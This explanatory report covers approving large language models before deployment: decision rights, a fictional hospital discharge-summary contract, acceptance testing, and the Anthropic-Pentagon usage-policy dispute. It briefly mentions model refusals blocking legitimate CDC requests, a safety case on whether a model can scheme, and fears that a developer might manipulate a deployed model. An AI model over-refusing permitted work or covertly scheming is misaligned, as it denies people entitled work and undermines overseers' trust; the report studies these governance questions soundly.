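# Approving a large language model before deployment: the steps, and who decides at each

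## The parties, the steps and the kinds of decision right

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. With further training it can draft, summarise, translate and answer questions, and hospitals, banks and government offices now use such models in their daily work. Most of these organisations order a model, or a product built on one, rather than train their own. Before it handles real cases, several parties judge whether it is fit for the job.

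The *developer* trains the model, or adapts an existing one, and supplies it. The *client* orders the model and puts it to use. An *evaluator* is a person or body outside the development team that tests the model and reports the findings. A *regulator* is a public authority acting under law or official policy. A ministry that buys a chatbot for its own staff is a client. The EU's AI Act uses "provider" and "deployer" for roughly the developer and the client, though its legal definitions differ slightly.

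None of these parties has all the relevant information. In *Deployers and developers*, Razis writes from the standpoint of Workday, a company that sells such tools. Razis says developers decide how a tool is designed and trained, but cannot reliably know their customers' data or the decisions customers will base on the output. Customers know both but usually took no part in the design. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that users may not know about limitations that someone earlier in the supply chain has already found. Whoever approves a model therefore relies partly on documents that another party wrote.

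### An invented example: discharge summaries

Suppose a hospital group discharges 200,000 patients a year, about 550 a day. For each patient, a doctor writes a discharge summary so that the family doctor knows what happened in hospital, which drugs the patient now takes and what needs following up. The group hires a company to provide an assistant that drafts the summary from the patient's record, for a hospital doctor to correct and sign. This company, the *adapting developer*, adapts a general-purpose model trained by another firm, the *original developer*.

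The group is fictional, but the product is realistic. *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* compared several ways of adapting three openly available models, using records from a Swiss hospital. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of the task, gave the best result, and the fine-tuned model beat larger models without that training. The physicians who graded the notes often disagreed with one another, which makes it harder to set a pass mark.

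At a Dutch hospital, eight clinicians graded 292 pairs of summaries without knowing whether a physician or a model had written each one. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the model's, and that 3.1% of the model's were rejected. At that rate, the invented hospital group would get about 6,200 unusable drafts a year. A rejected draft does not necessarily contain a *serious error*, meaning a fault that could cause substantial harm if nobody caught it, such as a wrong dose of a blood thinner. The group would want to know how many do before it signs.

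### Why the model and the system need separate approval

The *model* is the trained network. The *system* is the model together with its prompts (the standing instructions it receives), the data and tools it can reach, the interface and the human checks. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) makes a similar distinction in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, which governs federal agencies' use of AI. The memorandum describes a model as "a component of an information system" and defines "AI system" separately.

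The same model can be safe in one system and unsafe in another. If the hospital's software passes on the ward notes but leaves out the pharmacy record, the draft may omit a drug allergy, and no test of the model alone would reveal this. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) concludes for this reason that nobody can assess safety apart from the prompts, retrieved documents, tools and workflow around the model. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found by measurement that search access changes a model's output and that an accuracy score alone misses significant differences.

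The model matters as well as the system. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points to risks that the maker of the model can handle better than anyone downstream, such as the model reproducing sensitive training data. A hospital that rents a model, for example, cannot train this behavior out of it. Approval of the model therefore covers risks common to many uses, while approval of the system covers a particular *intended use*, the written statement of the tasks, users and setting for which the approval holds.

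Even specialists can be unclear about whether they are judging a model or the system built around it. Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument from evidence) that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to covertly pursue its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers could not tell whether the "AI model" in the argument was the network alone or also included memory, tools and guardrails. If an approval leaves this unclear, it is hard to check whether it covers what the client later installs.

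### The steps from order to later changes

Titles vary from one organisation to the next, but a typical set of documents and signatures looks like this.

| Step | Main document | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Contract, with intended use and acceptance terms | Authorised officers of client and developer |
| Development | Technical documentation, risk file, instructions for use | Developer's project or safety lead |
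| Evaluation | Evaluation report | Lead evaluator, for the findings only |
| Developer's release decision | Risk assessment with a recommendation | Developer's senior executives |
| Regulator's review, where there is one | Licence, certificate or decision letter | Official of the authority |
| Client's acceptance | Test results, impact assessment, acceptance certificate | Client's executive who takes on the risk |
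| Deployment | Authorisation to go live | Client's service manager and security officer |
| Later changes | Change notice and renewed assessment | Developer for the change, client for continued use |

*Release* is the developer's act of making a model available to others. It is followed by *acceptance*, the client's formal decision that the delivered product meets the order, and then by *deployment*, when the client puts the system into real use.

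The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a working document without official standing, give an example of how to arrange the order and delivery of a system. The client describes the intended purpose in an annex. Before delivery, the supplier tests the system against measures and thresholds set in advance, in the client's own environment if the client asks, and hands over its record of risks and tests. The clauses define delivery as the moment when the supplier informs the client that the system satisfies the agreed conditions. A client that wants the final decision on whether the system satisfies them has to secure that right elsewhere in the contract.

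The developer's executives decide whether to release a model. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions on the company's Risk Report and on deployment plans that follow from it. Under Microsoft's framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, executive officers or their delegates decide on a written recommendation.

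On the client's side, OMB requires an impact assessment before an agency deploys any "high-impact" AI, a category that includes systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The assessment ends with the signature of the person who accepts the risk. OMB treats this acceptance as separate from the ordinary security authorisation for information systems, so in the hospital example the medical director could accept the risk and the security officer could still hold the assistant back.

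In England, one mandatory NHS standard requires the supplier to assess clinical risks in the product, and another requires the hospital to assess the risks of using it locally (Shahidipour, 2026, *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*). The hospital has a right to see the supplier's safety case report. According to the consultancy 8fold Governance, a named clinician at the supplier, the clinical safety officer, signs off each release.

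Later changes can require the parties to repeat several steps. The European Commission clauses require a new conformity assessment (a check against the agreed requirements) when the supplier substantially modifies the system. OMB counts a modification as significant if it makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. If the original developer hosts the model, the client may have no control over when it changes.

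The order of the steps is less clear in practice than on paper. The Federation of American Scientists finds it unclear when in a US government purchase the risk and impact assessments should take place. The order also depends on what the client is buying.

### Three kinds of deal

A client can rent a *ready-made model*, usually through a software connection to the developer's servers. The developer has finished and released the model before the client orders it, so the client has almost no influence over development. The client can write prompts, connect its own data, add human checks, or go to a competitor. It often cannot inspect the model's internals. When agencies lack access to the code, model or data, OMB tells them to query the service and observe the outputs, or to send test data to the vendor and get results back.

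Even large buyers have limited power over vendors' contract terms. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, proposed a broad contract clause on AI. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* reports that industry pushed back and that the revised clause covers only language models that process government data, with an exemption for models embedded in common commercial products. If the US government has to compromise, a hospital group is unlikely to dictate terms to the same vendors.

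With an *adapted model*, as in the hospital example, the client shapes the last part of development. The hospital group supplies past records, picks out good summaries for the model to learn from, says which omissions matter and tries early versions. The original developer made all the earlier development decisions. There are also two release decisions, one by the original developer for the general-purpose model and one by the adapting developer for the assistant.

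Control over an adapted model depends partly on how it was adapted and where it runs. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, distinguish fine-tuning, which changes the model, from better prompts and from retrieval, which gives an unchanged model documents to draw on. The emergency-department assistant in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* uses a small open model on the hospital's own premises, so nobody outside the hospital can update it without notice.

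A *commissioned model* is one that the developer trains from scratch to the client's order. The client can influence the choice of training data, the languages, the behaviour the developer trains for and when work stops for review. It also has to know what to ask for, in some cases years before it can see the result. Such deals are rare for large models because of the cost. Hacker and colleagues conservatively estimate that developing a model as capable as GPT-4, now an old model, costs around $100 million. A small model for a narrow task costs far less.

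### Decision rights, from weakest to strongest

A *decision right* is the recognised power to settle a question or to take a defined part in settling it. The weakest is the right *to be informed*, because someone told after a decision has been made has no say in it. For example, once Anthropic's two executives have approved a Risk Report, they share it and their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in governing the company.

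The right *to advise* is the right to be heard before the decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives this right to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards that the company's leadership can approve or reject. In the decision roles defined by the consultancy Bain & Company, people who give input may not veto the proposal.

The next stronger right is *to receive a written answer to an objection*. If the hospital's chief pharmacist objects that the drafts leave out drugs the doctors have stopped, the executive who signs can still approve the assistant but must record why. Those reasons can then be read if a patient comes to harm. OMB's rules require an independent reviewer's comments to reach the person who accepts the risk, but they don't require that person to reply.

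The right *to delay* lets its holder postpone a step for a fixed time or until someone meets a condition. OpenAI (2025) said its board's Safety and Security Committee had the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, used the weaker phrase "request delays" when speaking to Fortune (2025), and declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release. A request that management may refuse is only advice, but a delay that lasts until the holder is satisfied can continue indefinitely, which amounts to a veto. The contract or policy has to specify who judges whether the condition is met.

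A *veto* lets a party stop a step on its own but not order it. Anthropic's board and Trust each have one when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose, because Anthropic's policy then requires both bodies to approve the Risk Report. Since April 2026 the Trust has also had to approve the company's choice of external reviewers, as Anthropic (2026) records in its log of changes.

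To *override* another party's decision is to replace it with one's own. Under OMB's memorandum, when an official at a US agency determines that a use of AI is not high-impact, the agency's chief AI officer may revisit the question and conclude that it is. Some vetoes can also be overridden. In Rogers and Blenko's *Who Has The D*, a Harvard Business Review article on decisions in companies, anyone who vetoes a proposal must either work out an alternative with the person who made it or take the matter to whoever has the final decision. This kind of veto is much weaker than one that can't be appealed, but people use the same word for both.

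The same party can have a strong decision right at one step and none at another. The hospital group has no say over the original developer's release, but it can veto deployment on its own wards.

### Doing the work, deciding and paying for harm

None of these rights determines who does the work. In the role chart in *HADA* (2025), a design for AI tools in bank lending, data scientists tune the tools but are only consulted when a business manager approves deployment. For an individual loan, the software carries out the decision and the business manager is accountable for it. A reorganisation can also change who prepares the evidence, whether or not it changes who approves a release. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns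 and Past Incident* (2026).

Liability for harm is a separate matter. Razis notes that under US federal law, an employer cannot transfer its duty not to discriminate to the vendor of a hiring tool, even though the vendor designed the tool and the employer may be unable to inspect it. *Regulating AI Agents* cites evidence that software suppliers have in some settings left users to manage risks they lack practical control over. In the hospital example, the adapting developer's engineers build the assistant, the medical director signs the acceptance and a ward doctor signs each summary. If a wrong dose gets through and injures a patient, those signatures are evidence of who approved what, but who pays depends on the contract and the country's law.

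## Writing the order: intended use, acceptance terms and deadlines

To reject a finished model, a client needs to point to a contract term that the model fails. The client writes those terms in the order, usually months before there is anything to test. It also has more bargaining power then than it will later, because it has paid nothing and can still go to a competitor.

### Intended use and excluded uses

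The hospital group wants to save doctors time on discharge summaries, but nobody can test a model against a wish like that. The order has to say which patients the assistant covers, which records it reads and what happens to a draft afterwards. For example:

> The assistant drafts discharge summaries in English for adult inpatients on medical and surgical wards, using the electronic record and the pharmacy record. A hospital doctor corrects and signs every summary before it leaves the hospital.

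Each phrase affects what goes into the test. The word "adult", for example, keeps children's records out of the test, so a good result will not be evidence about children. The order should therefore also list excluded uses, such as drafting for children or maternity patients, suggesting doses, and sending a summary that no doctor has signed.

Some excluded uses will happen anyway. The European Commission's model clauses define "Reasonably Foreseeable Misuse" as departures from the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. The supplier has to estimate the risks of such misuse and test whether its safeguards work against it. For example, a tired doctor may sign a draft without reading it, and the supplier has to plan for this even if the order forbids it.

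Under the same clauses, the supplier's sales materials and instructions help define the intended purpose, so a claim in a brochure can become a requirement for the system. The definition of intended purpose refers to the annex on data sets, but the description of that purpose belongs in Annex A. Clients who copy the clauses should correct this reference.

In memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), OMB director Vought tells US federal agencies to plan AI purchases with a team that covers areas such as IT, security, privacy and law. He also encourages them to specify results and leave the method to the vendor. The hospital would require every drug allergy in the record to appear in the summary, and the developer would work out how to do that.

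### Error classes and limits

A single quality score is a poor basis for acceptance, because better prose could raise the average while more doses came out wrong. The order can instead sort errors by the harm they could cause and set a limit for each class. The hospital's might look like this:

| Class | Examples | Limit | If the assistant misses the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | Wrong dose of a blood thinner; drug allergy left out | 1% of drafts | Hospital may reject |
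| Moderate | Routine follow-up appointment left out | 5% of drafts | Developer must correct and deliver again |
| Minor | Wrong ward name; clumsy wording | No more frequent than in doctors' own summaries | Developer fixes it after acceptance |

The 1% limit applies to drafts before a doctor has corrected them. With 200,000 discharges a year, it would allow 2,000 drafts with a serious error, or five or six a day. If doctors caught nine out of ten, 200 a year would still reach family doctors. The hospital could instead set the limit on signed summaries, which matter more to patients. But the result would then depend on how carefully its own doctors read, and the developer could fairly object to being held responsible for that.

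The order has to state whether a draft with three serious errors counts once or three times. It also has to state whether 1% is the most that graders may find in the sample or the most that the hospital will tolerate in the long run, since the rate in a sample can be lower than the long-run rate by chance.

A model can also meet an overall limit while making most of its errors in one group of patients. If a tenth of the patients take blood thinners and all the serious errors affect them, an overall rate of 1% means a rate of 10% in that group. The hospital should set separate limits for the few groups where it expects more errors, though each extra limit means more drafts to grade.

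### The "acceptance contract"

Software engineers have long written tests before the code that has to pass them. Liang (2026), in *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems*, applies this practice to language models, building on proposals by Farago and Parupally. Work starts from *acceptance contracts*, which are structured statements of what the system must do, what it must not do, how the team will measure this and who is accountable for the remaining risk. These are working documents inside a project and have no legal force of their own.

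The development loop is called "red-train-green". In the red stage, the team writes tests that the current system doesn't reliably pass. The team then improves the system by any available means, including new prompts, better retrieval, further training or a redesigned interface. The system is green when it meets all its release conditions with enough statistical confidence.

Liang divides the lifecycle into seven phases. The team defines the goals and unacceptable outcomes, turns them into measurable criteria, and builds the test sets and grading instructions. It changes the system only after finishing these steps. It then runs the tests repeatedly, with people judging the ambiguous cases, and releases the system if it passes. In the last phase, the team turns failures found in real use into permanent tests.

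Liang's worked example is an assistant that answers employees' questions about company policy. One contract requires a traceable citation to an approved source for every statement about eligibility. Another requires the assistant to reduce the help desk's load without pushing complaints above their existing level. A new version that handles more questions but makes more unsupported citations is not released. Someone may waive a condition, but the record then shows who approved the waiver and what risk remains. Changing a pass mark also requires a justification.

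Liang reports no trial of the method but proposes one, in which teams with the same time, models and documents would build the same application in different ways. Some would write acceptance tests first, some would adjust prompts by trial and error, and some would build first and run a benchmark afterwards. Without such a study, the claim that writing tests first leads to fewer faults in use is plausible but unproven. Liang also concedes that the tests may encode incomplete requirements or flawed grading rules, that developers may overfit to them, and that the method takes a lot of staff time.

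Even without that study, a client has good reason to write the tests early, because before delivery neither side knows which pass mark will favour it. After delivery both sides know, so any argument about the pass mark is also about money.

A harder problem in applying the method to a purchase is that it treats the test writers and the system's builders as one team. It matters who holds the tests when the developer's payment depends on the result.

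### Who holds the test data, and who grades

The hospital is better placed than the developer to write the test set because it knows its own patients and untidy records, although it may need to hire an evaluator to help. The developer knows how such models fail and has probably tested similar products, but it also has an incentive to choose records that its product handles well.

There is less agreement on whether the developer may see the test. Vought says that the vendor should not have access to the data an agency uses for independent evaluation, and that this data should resemble the data in real use as closely as possible. A developer that has seen the test can tune the assistant to those records, deliberately or not, which makes the score a poor guide to how the assistant will perform on future patients. But if the hospital shows the developer nothing, the developer has to guess what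 counts as a serious error and can't point out mistakes in the answer key.

The hospital can meet both concerns with two sets of records. It gives the developer the grading rules and a practice set of graded records at the start, and keeps a second set sealed for the decision. The sealed set is secret only the first time it is used. If the hospital explains a rejection by handing over the failed drafts, the developer can fix exactly those, so the next test needs new records. Secrecy is weaker still if the hospital rents the model, because the test records pass through the developer's servers.

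The order should cover graders as carefully as data, because physicians often disagree, as they did in the Swiss study. Suppose two doctors grade 500 drafts. One finds a serious error in eight and the other in seven, and they agree on only three. If a draft fails when either doctor objects, 12 drafts fail, or 2.4%. If it fails only when both object, three fail, or 0.6%. With a limit of 1%, the hospital can reject the assistant under the first rule but not the second.

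A third doctor could settle the nine disputed drafts. Liang recommends written grading rules with examples, a procedure for disagreements and occasional blind double grading. A language model can do some of the grading cheaply, but Liang would use it only for low-risk questions and check its grades against human ones. The graders should be people neither side can dismiss when it dislikes the result. The hospital's own doctors are the natural choice, but they may be lenient if they are eager to have the tool, or harsh if they don't want it.

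### Fixed limits, comparisons and staged delivery

A fixed limit is easy to apply but can be unreasonable, because the client may demand more of the model than it gets from its own staff. In the Dutch study, the physicians as well as the model would have failed a requirement that both reviewers trust 97% of the summaries.

Comparison with present practice avoids this, and it shows whether patients will be better or worse off, which the hospital's board will ask. But it roughly doubles the grading, since someone has to grade the doctors' summaries too. Doctors who know about the comparison may also write more carefully than usual. And if present practice is bad, a model can be equally bad and still meet a standard of "no worse than now".

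A fixed limit seems better for serious errors, provided the hospital has first graded a few hundred of its existing summaries to see whether 1% is realistic. For minor errors, where nobody has a strong view on the right number, a comparison is enough.

The client must also choose between a single delivery and several with corrections in between. A single delivery makes it simpler to decide whether to accept the product, but the hospital may learn only in the last month that the assistant never reads the pharmacy record. Staged deliveries reveal such faults sooner. They also suit an adapted model, because the hospital's doctors are already helping to shape it.

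When acceptance is done in stages, every retest is another chance to pass by luck. If an assistant that should fail has a 10% chance of passing one test, it has a 27% chance of passing at least one of three, even if each test uses fresh records and the assistant hasn't improved. The order should therefore cap the number of attempts. Repeated attempts also make it harder for the hospital to reject the assistant, because by the third one it has trained its staff and given its board a start date.

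A client renting a ready-made model can't order corrections, so it should test the model before signing the contract. Vought tells agencies to test vendors' proposed systems before awarding a contract, as far as practicable.

### Two official templates

An order can start from either the European Commission's clauses or M-25-22, which divide the work very differently. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* contains a full version for high-risk AI, a light version for other AI and a commentary. The table uses the high-risk version, dated February 2025.

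| | EU model clauses | US memorandum M-25-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary, for public buyers | Binding on most federal agencies |
| Who tests | Supplier, before delivery | Agency, or the vendor under close monitoring |
| Test data | Described in an annex to the contract | Agency's own, hidden from the vendor |
| Pass marks | Blank annex for the client to fill in | Agency defines its own measures |
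| Access to evidence | Everything needed to show compliance, plus a yearly audit | Access and time for independent testing |
| If the system falls short | Supplier must fix defects in a set time or be in default | Contract may require fixes or a return to an earlier version |
| Acceptance and deadlines | Left to the main contract | No specific terms |

M-25-22 is the better model for finding out whether the system works, because the client tests it on data the vendor has not seen. If an agency lets the vendor do the testing, it must require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, where practicable. The EU clauses rely much more on the supplier, who also judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The supplier does not have to hand over its records of risks and tests before delivery, so a client that wants to read them first should ask for them some weeks before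 then.

The EU clauses are stronger once something has gone wrong. The client may audit the supplier once per calendar year, or after a substantial modification, and may use an independent auditor. The audit can include interviews with the supplier's staff and visits to its premises. If the supplier doesn't fix the defects within the reasonable period the client sets, it is automatically in default. The client pays the auditor and normally compensates the supplier for its costs, but it owes the supplier nothing if the audit uncovers a breach. Slaughter and May's *Commission updates model contractual clauses for AI procurement* notes that the light version lacks these rights, so a client who picks that version needs to add its own.

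A client could sensibly take the testing terms from M-25-22 and the audit terms from the EU clauses, but it would still have to write the acceptance terms itself. According to Slaughter and May, the Commission acknowledges in its commentary that the clauses do not cover acceptance, delivery deadlines or liability.

Both templates may also commit the supplier to providing more evidence than it has. US agencies have faced additional requirements for language models since OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), and in October 2026 the Pentagon issued contract templates to implement them. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, quotes the Pentagon's warning that more information is available the closer a contractor is to the original developer in the supply chain. The hospital's supplier is an adapting developer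 and can't hand over training records it never received. Before signing, the hospital should ask which documents the original developer will release.

### Rejection, silence and delay

The broadest ground for rejection is that the client is not satisfied. This gives the client a nearly unconditional veto, and a developer that agrees to it will probably charge for the risk. A closed list of grounds is easier to negotiate. The hospital's list would include serious errors above the agreed limit, missing test records, and any difference between the version it tested and the version it will receive.

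Contracts can also provide for *deemed acceptance*, under which the client accepts by staying silent for a set period. Developers have a fair reason to want this, since a client could otherwise use the product for months while putting off the decision and the payment. But the period can easily be too short to evaluate a language model. If one draft takes ten minutes to grade, 500 drafts take each doctor about 83 hours, or 21 weeks for a doctor who can spare four hours a week.

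Deemed acceptance is especially risky when combined with the EU clauses, under which the supplier itself declares delivery. If the main contract treats 14 days of silence after delivery as acceptance, the supplier's declaration starts the 14 days, and the hospital loses its veto if it does nothing in that time. It's safer to require a signature and protect the supplier in another way, such as a waiting fee when the hospital decides late.

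Using the system can count as acceptance too. The order should say that a trial on one ward doesn't.

A regulator's review can delay delivery even when nobody is at fault. Under the voluntary US scheme of June 2026, for example, the government can examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* notes that this could shift the timelines of projects that depend on those models. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, advise companies not to make commitments that assume a model will be available on its release day. They also recommend designing products so that the model can be replaced with another.

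Whoever could have avoided such a delay should pay for it. The adapting developer can build on a model that is already available, so if it chooses to wait for a newer one, it should pay for the wait. If the hospital changes the intended use and this triggers a new review by a medical regulator, the hospital should pay. If both sides have done their part and the regulator is slow, the order can postpone the delivery date and leave each side to pay its own costs.

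### The hospital's order

With these choices made, the main terms of the hospital's order fit on a page:

1. The assistant is for the intended use stated above, without the excluded uses. Any change to the use or the limits needs both signatures.
2. At most 1% of the drafts in the test may contain a serious error. Two hospital doctors grade each draft, and a third from outside the hospital decides where they disagree.
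3. The hospital chooses the test records from recent discharges and keeps them from the developer's staff. The developer receives the grading rules and 200 graded practice records, without patients' names, when the work starts.
4. The developer delivers the first version by 1 June 2027. Three weeks earlier it hands over its own test results, a list of known faults and the version number of the underlying model.
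5. The hospital decides within eight weeks of each delivery. Silence is not acceptance, but the hospital pays a fixed weekly fee if it is late.
6. After a rejection the developer has six weeks to correct the assistant. It may do this twice, and the hospital uses new test records each time.
7. The medical director signs the acceptance or rejection. The developer's chief executive signs a statement that the delivered version is the one the developer tested. The order gives both people's names and one deputy for each.
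8. If the hospital has not accepted the assistant by 31 March 2028, either side may withdraw by written notice. The developer then deletes the patient records.

If both rounds of correction take their full time, the last decision falls on 8 February 2028, which leaves about seven weeks for other delays. A regulator's review can move the delivery dates but not the final date. Without a final date, the hospital could wait for a product that never gets good enough, and the developer could have to keep correcting it indefinitely at a fixed price.

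Either side may leave after that date, whatever caused the delay. A developer that is losing money on the project could therefore delay it on purpose until it is free to leave. To prevent this, the order should treat compensation separately from the right to leave, so that a developer that withdraws after missing its own deadlines still owes compensation.

### What happens with "accurate and safe"

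Suppose the hospital had written only that the assistant must be "accurate and safe". The test finds serious errors in 15 of 500 drafts, and the medical director refuses to sign. The developer replies that 97% of the drafts had no serious error, that doctors make mistakes in their own summaries and that a doctor corrects every draft anyway. All three points are true and consistent with the order.

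The medical director can still reject a product that isn't accurate and safe, but the hospital now has to prove that this one isn't. If it withholds payment and a court later finds that 3% was acceptable, the hospital will have breached the contract. Its lawyers may well advise it to accept the assistant and ask for improvements. Under the order with a 1% limit, the hospital would only have to show the graders' results.

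Even a long, professional-looking contract can leave a client in this position. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the EU clauses' article on accuracy "an empty shell" because it leaves the required levels to a blank annex. If a client attaches the clauses without filling in the annex, the contract requires little more than "an appropriate level of accuracy".

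Vague wording does less damage when the client can stop using the system without giving a reason. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the US government's new purchasing clause requires only "reasonable efforts" to give factual answers, but also lets the government suspend use at any time. A hospital group without that bargaining power can still fix a vague order by agreeing on numbers with the developer before the first test.

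## Who decides what the model may be used for

The hospital decided which uses its own order would exclude. Developers also exclude uses, and a client that rents or adapts a model takes on those exclusions even if it hasn't read them. The original developer's *usage policy*, the list of uses it forbids, normally binds the adapting developer and, through it, the hospital. The original developer can therefore forbid uses that the hospital wants and the law allows.

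### Contracts, refusals and safeguards

A developer can limit how its model is used by writing restrictions into the contract, training the model to refuse certain requests, or running software that detects and blocks forbidden uses. Anthropic does all three for the commercial version of its model Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

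A contract term is the easiest of these to break and also the easiest to change, because the client can negotiate the wording before signing. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the Defense Department and couldn't see how the department used the model. A developer in that position depends on the client's honesty or on someone reporting a breach.

Trained refusals are part of the model, so a client that rents the model can't remove them, but it can explain its setting in the prompt, ask for another version or switch to a competitor. A client that holds a copy of the model can train it further, if the licence allows. Refusals can also block uses that nobody meant to forbid. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix this.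 The hospital could have the same problem if the model refuses to state how many tablets a patient took in an overdose.

Developers usually run their safeguards on their own servers, alongside the model. These often include *classifiers*, programs that score each request or answer for signs of a forbidden use. The client can get only the changes that the developer agrees to make. Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security users, had a much weaker safeguard. It recorded risk scores but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

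### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the department had not regarded these limits as a security risk. The department had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the limits were in force.

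In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, calls such language highly unusual.

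Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company excluded autonomous warfare because Claude could not yet do the job reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. He said it excluded surveillance because AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and because Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of its model. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a *supply-chain risk*, a label that lets the department shut a supplier out of sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

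On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal letter reached the company on 4 March. That morning Under Secretary Emil Michael, whose memorandum justified the designation, sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

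Part of the dispute was about exceptions. Michael's memorandum accused Anthropic of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Michael later traced the accusation to a December 2025 meeting, at which Anthropic's leaders reportedly said that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California ruling, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. If Michael's account of the meeting is right, though, the department took Anthropic's offer of flexibility to mean that it would need a company's permission in the middle of an operation.

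### The court rulings

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it had to bring two cases because the department had made two designations under different statutes. It won one case and lost the other.

On 27 August, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The court held that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. It also held that the statute in that case covers covert sabotage, and that a supplier who openly insists on a contract term is not a saboteur. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it runs on the department's systems, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new model before use. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic might switch Claude off during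 an operation, and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version.

That argument did better in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September under a 2018 procurement security law. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the department considered authorised. At the hearing in May, the judge who later wrote the majority opinion had set aside the worry about a remote off switch and pointed to the model's unpredictability, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports. Anthropic's lawyer answered such worries by saying that the government can just not buy a model that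 doesn't meet its needs, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

For now, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. The California ruling still blocks the president's order to all agencies and Hegseth's wider ban on contractors, although Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that an appeal was likely. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case it had lost, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably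 take the case.

Neither court held that a developer must supply its model for every lawful use. Lin also accepted that the department may choose its AI vendor. The courts disagreed about what action the department may take, beyond switching vendors, against a developer that refuses a use. The government threatened to compel supply but never did, so no court has ruled on whether it may.

### What OpenAI agreed to

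OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes passages from the contract and wording that the parties added on 2 March.

| | Anthropic's terms before the break | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Any use the policy doesn't exclude | "All lawful purposes" |
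| Autonomous weapons | Lethal autonomous warfare excluded | Excluded where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | Mass surveillance of Americans excluded | Intentional domestic surveillance of Americans excluded, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Safeguards during use | Risk scores that Anthropic couldn't see | Safeguards that OpenAI runs and updates |
| Developer's staff | Supply the model and respond to feedback | Cleared engineers and safety researchers take part |

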